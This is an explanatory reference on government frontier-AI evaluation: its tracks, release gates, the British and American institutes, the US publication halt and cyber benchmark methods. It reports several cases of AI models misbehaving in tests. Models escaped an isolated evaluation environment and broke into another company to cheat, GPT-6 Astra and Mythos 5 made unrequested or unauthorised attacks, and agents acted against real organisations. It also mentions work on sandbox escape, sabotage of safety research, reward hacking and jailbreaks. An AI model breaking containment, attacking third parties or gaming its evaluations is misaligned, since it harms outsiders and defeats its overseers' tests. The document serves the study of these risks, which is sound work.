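# Evaluation tracks for frontier AI: what governments test, how results affect releases, and how to cover the tracks together

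## Evaluation tracks, release gates and the institutes that run the tests

Frontier AI evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and tests the protections that developers put around those abilities. Governments began this work in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute for it. The companies that build the models and some independent firms also test them. The results can affect whether a company releases a model, who can use it, and under what restrictions.

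A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what any AI system can do at the time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes how the British institute chooses which systems to test. It picks those likely to match or beat the current state of the art across general abilities. It treats the amount of computing power used in training as a rough predictor, since models trained with more tend to be more capable. The institute admits that this method could miss a risky model. It also argues for retesting models after release, for instance when the developer connects one to new tools or outsiders find a new way to improve its performance.

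An evaluation track is a continuing series of tests for one kind of risk, with its own tasks, measures and results. In a cyber track, for example, testers give each new model hacking tasks from the same stock so that they can compare it with earlier models. The institutes divide the risks slightly differently. The British institute lists misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), autonomous systems, safeguards and effects on society. The American institute, now called CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has separate teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

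"Dangerous capability" covers three of these tracks: cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomy (a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help). Listing it as a fourth track counts the same tests twice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a dangerous capability as an impressive skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Hacking and laboratory troubleshooting skills do that, and so does autonomy, because an attacker with a self-sufficient model needs fewer skilled people. The safeguards track is separate because it measures the protections on a model rather than the abilities behind them.

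### Four questions about one model

Testers can examine the same model in the same field in four ways, and the results of one are a poor guide to the results of the others. Suppose a small firm keeps its customer records on a server with an unpatched flaw, and the testers build a copy of the firm's network in a laboratory.

Capability tests measure whether the model can break in by itself. The testers connect the model to the network, tell it to find a string of text hidden on the server, and leave it to work. The British institute, UK AISI, uses this "capture the flag" format extensively, partly because a program can score the test by checking whether the model returned the string.

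To test whether a model helps a person break into computer systems, testers measure uplift, the difference between what the same person can achieve with and without the model. They might recruit people with little hacking experience, give half of them the model and the rest only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. The amount of uplift depends heavily on what the model's help is compared with. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, whereas UK AISI compares the model with existing tools such as internet search. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives plenty of uplift by FedScoop's definition and almost none by UK AISI's.

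A model's capability and the uplift it provides don't always match. A model that gets stuck halfway through the network may still help a novice get further than they would alone. A model may also know a great deal without bringing anyone closer to harm. CSIS gives the example of one that can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply the centrifuges. People in the field do conflate capability and uplift. A researcher at the data company Scale AI told FedScoop that its chemistry benchmark was meant to study uplift for novices, but the benchmark consists of 600 questions that the company put to about 30 models, so it tests capability, and one can at best infer uplift from the results.

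Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. To test whether a model breaks in when nobody asked it to, the testers give it an innocent job on the laboratory network, such as listing the machines, leave the flawed server within reach, and watch. A real case came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS relates it, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI had set out to measure whether the models could attack, but their attack on a real company was evidence about their propensity.

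The safeguards track tests whether a model's protections hold. Testers take the product as customers will get it and ask for help with the break-in, first openly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They measure how much effort it takes to get that help. Effective safeguards don't remove the model's hacking ability, so a good result in this track isn't evidence of a low score in the cyber track.

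### Elicitation, and why failure proves little

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied its output is, train it further on similar tasks, or bypass its refusals. They can also build software around it, called scaffolding, that lets it use files and the internet and retry after mistakes. More computing power during the test can help too.

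A model that never reaches the server may lack the skill, but it may also have refused the task, run out of time, or lacked a tool that any real attacker would have supplied. UK AISI also raises the concern that someone might in future manipulate a system so that it fails particular tests. The score is the same in all these cases. A success is much more informative, because it shows that the model has the ability. A failure shows only that the testers' effort did not bring the ability out, which is weak evidence if they made little effort. UK AISI wrote of its own methods that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated attacker would.

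Elicitation can also inflate a model's results if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI tunes prompts on one set of tasks and scores models on another. The institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber, so a weak score in one area does not show that a model is weak in the others. When a task is too hard for current models, it recommends partial credit for the steps completed, which distinguishes a model that reached a server's login page from one that never found the server.

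### Release gates and their weight

A release gate bars a developer from releasing a model, or allows only a partial release, until stated conditions are met. (CSIS uses "gates" differently, to mean the point at which a harmful act becomes feasible for a given actor.) UK AISI hopes that testers will set capability thresholds in advance, decide which test results count as crossing each one, and specify what action follows. In its account of its first year, it said it had just begun work on its thresholds. Some company policies and a few laws now contain a form of release gate.

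Release-gate weight is how much a result in one track can change a release by itself. No official scale exists, so the four steps in the table are this reference's own, ordered from the lightest consequence to the heaviest. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which a model has broken into the laboratory network.

| Step | What happens to the release | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
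| Informs | The developer or a government learns the result, and the release goes ahead as planned | The developer describes the break-in in the model's documentation |
| Requires safeguards | The release goes ahead once certain protections are in place | The developer adds a classifier, a program that screens out requests for help with hacking |
| Restricts access | Only some users get the model, or its full abilities | Only vetted security teams may use it for hacking tasks |
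| Stops | Nobody outside gets the model until something changes | The developer holds the model back |

A test's weight depends on its result and the rule applied to that result. The same break-in might only provide information when an institute without powers reports it, but stop a release when the developer's own policy names that result as a limit. Heavy weight doesn't imply good evidence, since a company can attach a drastic consequence to a crude test, and careful studies can serve only as information.

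### The bodies that test

UK AISI has operated since November 2023 and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a government body with no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but its findings feed into regulation and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The American institute has had three names. It began in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute's mandate, according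 to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examples that do not include autonomy.

On paper CAISSI answers to the director of NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, but its position is weak. Transformer notes that no statute defines its responsibilities and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed it. A bill to put its role into law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, got as far as a committee session in June 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to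 report informally to a White House office. The last claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously.

The British institute is also much larger than the American centre. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the American budget to about $15 million for 2026. It puts the British budget at almost six times that, and the British staff at more than three times the American. By either estimate, the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

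The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets it demand information from developers and evaluate models itself, neither of which the British or American institute can compel. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings government testing bodies together to compare methods and run joint exercises, but it has no authority over releases.

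Developers' own teams see a model first and can access every version of it. But they work for the company that wants to sell it, and UK AISI lists freedom from that conflict of interest among the main benefits of outside testing. Outside testers that are private firms have only limited independence, since AI companies can restrict their access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press observes.

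### How voluntary access works

The British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers agree to let them. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American institute, CAISI, since 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's directives (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Tom's Hardware, every major American developer was then taking part. The agreements provide for evaluation before and after release and for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. Transformer reported that later that month the Department of Commerce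 removed a section of its website about the agreements without explaining why.

NIST says developers frequently give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. They do so because a model that refuses to hack will fail a hacking test however skilled it is, so a capability test on the finished product can end up testing its safeguards instead. UK AISI therefore wants both a "helpful only" model, which lacks the training to decline harmful requests and is used to measure capability, and the version customers will use. It also asks to switch the surrounding protections on and off, to train the model further, and to see the developer's own test results so that it can check its findings against them.

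UK AISI does much of its work before the model arrives, writing down its methods, baselines and report format because the developer may be about to launch. Automated tests take a few days. Expert attacks and studies with human participants can take several weeks, so the institute plans to run them only when quicker tests reveal something worrying. It has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though how similar the proxy must be is an open question. It also seeks guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, to protect the test questions.

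The institute then sends its findings to the developer, ideally before launch. UK AISI considers the science too young to certify a model as safe based on these findings. An institute's results therefore only provide information, unless a company policy, a law or a government decision gives them more weight.

The United States now has a second voluntary channel. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit certain models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The National Security Agency is to run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require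 a licence or clearance. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Access that depends on goodwill can also lapse. In September 2026 reports emerged that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. UK AISI said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release, as NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He said in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test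 latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was already working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

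## What government institutes publish in each track

Government institutes publish only some of their test results, and how much depends on the track. UK AISI reports the hacking skills of named models, but reports most of its chemistry and biology results as trends across many models. The American institute's recent assessments focus on Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison.

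The table covers 2025 and 2026. In a repeated series, an institute repeats the same kind of test on new models. "Withheld" means the institute runs the tests but keeps the results or the tasks private. A dash means the institute's assessments and posts contain no result for that track.

| Track | UK AISI | CAISI / CAISSI | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Repeated series, naming models | Repeated series on Chinese models; reports on American models apparently withheld since June 2026 | Single study |
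| Chemical and biological | Repeated series, as aggregates; task details withheld; more laboratory research announced but not published | Capability results withheld; refusal tests published | – |
| Autonomy | Repeated series, as aggregates | – | – |
| Safeguards | Repeated series, mostly as aggregates | Repeated series on Chinese models | – |
| Propensity | Repeated series, naming models | – | – |
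| Human influence | Single studies on separate questions | Single study of propaganda, not repeated in the 2026 assessments | – |

The table has no columns for Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India, France or the EU AI Office, but they may have published work in these tracks.

### Where UK AISI names models

The broadest British publication is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. It covers cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, effects on society, and "loss of control", a category for skills such as self-replication that a model would need to escape human oversight. Its main charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, so readers can see how fast the frontier moved in each track. The institute states that it doesn't aim to compare specific models or developers.

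AISI lists six methods in the report, from automatically scored questions to uplift studies with human participants, but notes that the published results don't reflect all of them. It also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. For chemistry and biology, it gives the size of its two private question sets (over 280 questions each) and explains how it set the human baseline, so outsiders can judge the design without seeing the questions.

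The institute's cyber posts are more specific, and no other track lets an outsider follow the abilities of individual models so closely. AISI's *Blog*, an index of its posts since February 2024, lists separate spring 2026 evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July it covered GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, three Chinese models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Other cyber posts compare seven models on two simulated networks and track how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is growing.

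Propensity comes second, though AISI doesn't use that label. It files most of this work under "Red Team", along with its attacks on safeguards. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. An April 2026 update on its methods focused on whether models would sabotage safety research. In September it reported on unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, and in October on why Mythos 5 had carried out an unrequested attack during the institute's own testing.

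The two 2026 posts labelled "Chem-Bio" both appeared on 26 October and concern ways of limiting access to biological capabilities. One describes a test of whether removing dangerous data before training protects open-weight protein models. The other is about whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would weaken any attempt to control who gets those tools. Neither is a report on a named general-purpose model, so they don't show how much GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5 knows about viruses.

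For autonomy, the institute published RepliBench, a benchmark of self-replication skills, in spring 2025. In March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments used for testing. Its regular autonomy results appear in the Trends Report. Its studies of human influence each measure something different, so they don't show a trend. One on persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025, and later ones examined whether a user's phrasing makes a model more sycophantic and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

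In its safeguards work, UK AISI publishes its principles and some of its attack methods, and works privately with developers on the weaknesses it finds. Some of these findings reach the public through the developers' own documentation, and the developers decide what to include. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI.

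### CAISSI's teams and its assessments

CAISSI has six teams. Besides those for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for agent security, NIST lists three with a wider remit:

- Applied Systems studies AI in real workplaces, including through uplift studies of productivity.
- Frontier Assessment works with developers on tests before release and compares American with foreign models.
- Partnerships manages the agreements with companies and helps to develop voluntary standards.

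No team has autonomy or propensity in its name, but the agent security team covers reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. Frontier Assessment also writes reports, briefings and memos for the rest of the government, so some of the centre's work is not meant for the public.

The centre's largest public assessment covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks and looked at performance, cost, security and adoption. It also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This count is the closest result to a test of human influence in the American publications, although it measures what models write and not whether readers believe it.

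CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, cyber, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on propaganda. Its only specialised biology test measured whether the model would answer sensitive questions, and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test belongs to the safeguards track and does not measure biological skill.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly published the latest assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier, and its weights were due to be released shortly afterwards. The assessment covers only cyber, and the institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted. They call the results preliminary, and updated the page on 12 August.

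All three assessments also contain information about American models. The appendix on GLM-5.2 gives scores for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which CAISI tested with some protections switched off. But these comparison scores are much less informative than a report on the model itself. The two institutes published such reports in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both before deployment. AISI lists no later joint report on an American model. That leaves most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations unpublished.

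It has published more freely on methods. NIST lists one document on the statistics of evaluating language models, AI 800-3, and another on current practice after deployment, AI 800-4. Less is public about NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which had grown to about 280 members by its relaunch in 2026. NIST then gave it six task groups, including one for chemical and biological security. NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

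### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction, and that it would apply while the government implemented the president's executive order on AI. Testing inside the government continued. The sources also said White House officials had ordered CAISI's May announcement of new testing agreements removed.

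The instruction was in force by 9 June. President Trump signed the order on Tuesday 2 June. The Journal's story says he signed it "last week", and according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the story came out on a Tuesday, which would be 9 June. On 30 June, the office of Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's own party, made his objection public in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), announcing that he had written to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser.

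Yet two assessments of Chinese models appeared in July. They can't have been under way when the halt began, because both models came out later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes a stock-market value from 17 July, so the public version dates from at least five weeks after the halt began.

One explanation is that the halt covered only American models, despite the Journal's general wording. Another is that it first covered all models and the administration then made an exception. The administration could have justified an exception by citing the president's 2025 AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted in its DeepSeek announcement. No official has publicly confirmed either explanation. Either way, the effect by July was that the centre could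 publish on Chinese models and no report devoted to an American one appeared.

The GLM-5.2 appendix gives scores for American models, so the secrecy can't have extended to every such score. It seems to have applied to reports whose subject is an American model, the ones that could embarrass an American company or complicate its release.

In a letter of 13 August to the Secretary of Commerce, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The July assessments support his claim, but the June instruction doesn't explain this narrower gap in reporting. The press release accompanying the letter, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), cites press reports and connects the gap with the lack of permanent leadership.

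By November the halt looked wider. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the centre stopped publishing its research, and mentions no exception for Chinese models. The wording may be loose, since the article doesn't mention the July assessments. It also dates the first questions from Congress to August, although Budd had asked in June. The administration's original condition doesn't help predict when the halt will end. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework under the executive order in August but had still not released it on 6 October. The centre's reports on American models had not resumed either.

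### Money, leadership and the White House

The centre had little money and several changes of leadership during this period. In April the administration removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST has been acting head since, according to AP. At the end of September none of the six teams was hiring.

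The British institute's budget is six to eight times the centre's, and Congress has considered narrowing the gap. Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. That would still be about a quarter of the British institute's budget. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it, and Transformer wrote that it had almost no chance in the current Congress.

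More money would pay for more tests, but it would not by itself bring back the centre's reports on American models. Those reports stopped because of an instruction from officials, which came while the centre was still testing.

The centre reports informally to a White House office, so it is unclear who controls its findings. According to AP, critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this neglects the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

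Others told AP that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because an independent centre does little to protect the public if nobody consults it. Transformer found that people with access to the president fought among themselves over the administration's decisions about Anthropic's models earlier in 2026, and that CAISI's tests had little influence on those decisions.

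But influence of this kind makes publication more important. When a testing body reports to a political office, outsiders can detect a softened finding only if they see the evidence behind it, and the administration has closed off much of it. There was some reason for caution even before the new arrangement. When the DeepSeek assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the official release that the report made clear "that American AI dominates". The measurements may well be sound, and readers can check his claim against them in the full report, which they couldn't do with a private briefing.

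### The International Network and other institutes

The International Network's joint exercises focus on testing methods. In the exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Only cybersecurity clearly belongs to one of the tracks. The stated purpose was to improve how institutes test agents, so the exercise is better evidence about the tests than about how dangerous any model is.

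The network has since turned to developing common evaluation practices. It published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI, which NIST announced on its website. AISI wrote about areas of consensus in February 2026, before a summit in India, and about best practice on 23 July, after the members had met in Seoul. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities, so readers can't compare a British score with a Japanese or Canadian one until the members agree on how much to use.

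The British institute also has agreements with individual countries. In 2024 it announced a partnership with Canada's institute and a collaboration with the French research institute Inria. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian institute to work on evaluation practice and share findings, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. These documents commit the parties to cooperate and contain no test results. The European AI Office has the legal power to see developers' evidence, but that power doesn't oblige anyone to publish it.

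### What should come next

Few institutes have made firm promises about future publications. In December 2025, AISI said it aimed to release more of its chemistry and biology research on how using a model affects people's success in laboratory work, but it gave no date. This would add more than anything else the institutes have announced, because the public results are mainly about what models know and write.

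In cyber, the next American publication should be the White House testing framework. Gold reported that two Democratic senators asked in October about industry influence on it. The framework will include some information about procedure, but the executive order provides for classified benchmarks, so the results may not be published. The current assessment of Kimi K3 is preliminary, and neither institute has promised a fuller one.

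For safeguards and propensity, the British plans mostly concern the conditions for safe testing. On 1 October, after the incident in its own cyber tests, AISI described the security changes it had made and what remained to be done. On 12 October it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers and how it will work with companies on them. It has not announced another report on autonomy, but it calls the Trends Report its first, which suggests a second, and new autonomy figures would most likely appear there.

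### Secrecy and publication

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A realistic task about making a pathogen is a partial set of instructions, so publishing it would help the people the test is meant to guard against. Publication also spoils the test, because the tasks can end up in the data that developers use to train their next model. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in the GLM-5.2 assessment the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI had built. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public tasks, but the private score doesn't depend on whether it had.

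Keeping the scores secret is harder to justify. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes its private benchmarks and gives the results without revealing the tasks, and UK AISI does much the same. But publishing some scores could be dangerous. If an institute announced that one model was far better than the rest at helping novices grow a virus, malicious users would know which model to try. This may be part of why UK AISI usually names models in its cyber results and reports aggregates in biology, though it hasn't said so.

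Cyber scores carry some of the same risk, and the institutes have published them anyway. In July, days before anyone could download Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. Defenders need that warning because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. When an American company runs a model on its own servers, it can fix a weakness before the institute publishes. Software security has long used delays like this, and AISI has explored with the National Cyber Security Centre how to adapt the approach to AI safeguards. This supports delaying publication, but not halting it indefinitely.

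Voluntary access is a more awkward problem, since a company that expects an embarrassing report might offer less access or none. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against this. According to the Hindustan Times story, it lobbied to preserve CAISI's power and called for the centre to have more resources. But the public assessments had mostly covered OpenAI's Chinese rivals, and the company might support CAISI less after a critical report on its own flagship model.

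American advocates of publication mainly cite competition. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in *CAISI Letter* that more published research from CAISI would help American companies that build models and benchmarks. In August, five Democratic senators made a related argument about the government's restrictions on access to new models. Their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, warned that customers who face sudden disruptions from a "black-box" process may turn to Chinese models. The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, and an institute could divide its test reports in the same way.

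The better argument for publication is that testers make mistakes. The UK's disclosure that agents in its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations is embarrassing, but it lets other testers check their own environments for the same faults. Publishing methods and scores lets others look for measurement errors too. Nobody outside the US government can look for such errors in its tests of American models, including tests that officials may rely on when deciding whether to object to a release.

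## Automated tasks and simulated attacks

Most published evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from tasks that software can grade. Testers can run the same tasks on every new model, as often as they can afford, without recruiting anyone. The tasks range from written questions, which are the simplest, through single hacking puzzles and software jobs that would take a person hours, to simulated attacks on whole networks. The more realistic tasks give better evidence about real harm, but testers have fewer of them and repeat them less often, so the results are less certain.

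### Question sets

AISI gave its private biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience to find out how hard the questions were. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. A model overtook them at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 the best score was about 60% higher than theirs. These differences are relative, so the best score was about 61% of the marks. That leaves room for the questions to distinguish between strong models, but comparing models with experts is no longer very useful because frontier models now routinely beat them.

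Models did even better on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Every frontier model that the institute was testing by late 2025 beat the experts on these, and the best scored almost 90% higher. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that included images from the laboratory.

The institute also asks models to write full instructions for an experiment, which other models then mark from 1 to 10. Instructions that score below 5 lack an essential component. Models first wrote feasible instructions in late 2024, and AISI tested some of them in a laboratory to check the marks. Agents did less well at designing a piece of DNA on a computer. They could find the sequences they needed but struggled to finish the design.

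Language models do much of this grading, so the scores are only as reliable as the graders, and the institute says that validating the graders remains a significant focus. Laboratory trials with novices are needed to determine whether correct answers help anyone in practice.

Scores on public question sets have bunched near the top. CAISI gave five models GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The models scored between 90.4% and 95.5%, each with an error of about two points. Mythos Preview got 92.9% and Opus 4.8 got 90.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But on a test of building software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, a difference that the science questions alone would not have revealed.

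A low score on a knowledge test is still informative if the elicitation was thorough, because a model that doesn't know a subject is unlikely to be much help with it. But a high score no longer distinguishes a new model from last year's.

### Single hacking tasks

AISI grades its short cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with up to ten years, and eight for experts. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later they completed half, and during 2025 a model completed an expert task for the first time.

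Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6% on the hardest version of CTF-Archive, a collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. On ExploitBench the order was reversed, with Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7%. The gap on CTF-Archive is small enough to be chance, unlike the gap on ExploitBench, but neither benchmark alone would show which model is better at hacking.

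ExploitBench comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The headline score is the percentage of available flags that the model captured across all 41 tasks.

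The flags matter because the headline score can hide the most important result. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it scored 32%, more than half of Mythos Preview's score. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The percentages alone would have made Kimi K3 look much closer to the frontier than it was. The count of zero still leaves some doubt, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in eight.

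Scores also vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 got 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, but 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points, in the CAISI report dated two weeks earlier. This difference doesn't affect the comparison with the leading models, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

### Time horizons

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose. Time horizons are an attempt to measure performance in a more meaningful unit, the length of task a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI uses it for cyber tasks.

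Each task needs a length, which is the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The testers then run a model on all the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. In METR's method, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is:

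p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The number a reflects the model's general ability, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. The 50% horizon is the length t where ln t = a/b. The 80% horizon is always shorter, with ln t = (a − ln 4)/b. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% horizon was 16 minutes, meaning it would complete four out of five tasks of that length if they resembled the ones in the suite.

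A second curve, fitted to the horizons of the best models at each date, shows how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 the institute estimated eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which raises the implied growth in a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

Part of the change probably comes from the period covered, because the chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023. The research firm Lyptus found a similar contrast in its own cyber tests with ten professional security experts. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks since late 2024, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. These groups used different tasks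 and got broadly similar answers for the recent period, which supports the trend better than any single estimate does.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of the institute's trends in spring 2026. AISI says it is unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. The estimate for earlier models is fairly robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

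Long horizons are hard to measure. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the institute has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and all six once the testers removed its compute limit. If a model almost never fails, the curve never comes down, and the testers can't tell where it would cross 80%. These results show that both models have long horizons, but they put almost no upper limit on them.

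### Computing budgets

Those horizons also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Testers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the institute acknowledges that the results therefore understate what models can do.

Until late 2025 this mattered less, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Since then, AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which shortens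 the doubling time by more than a third.

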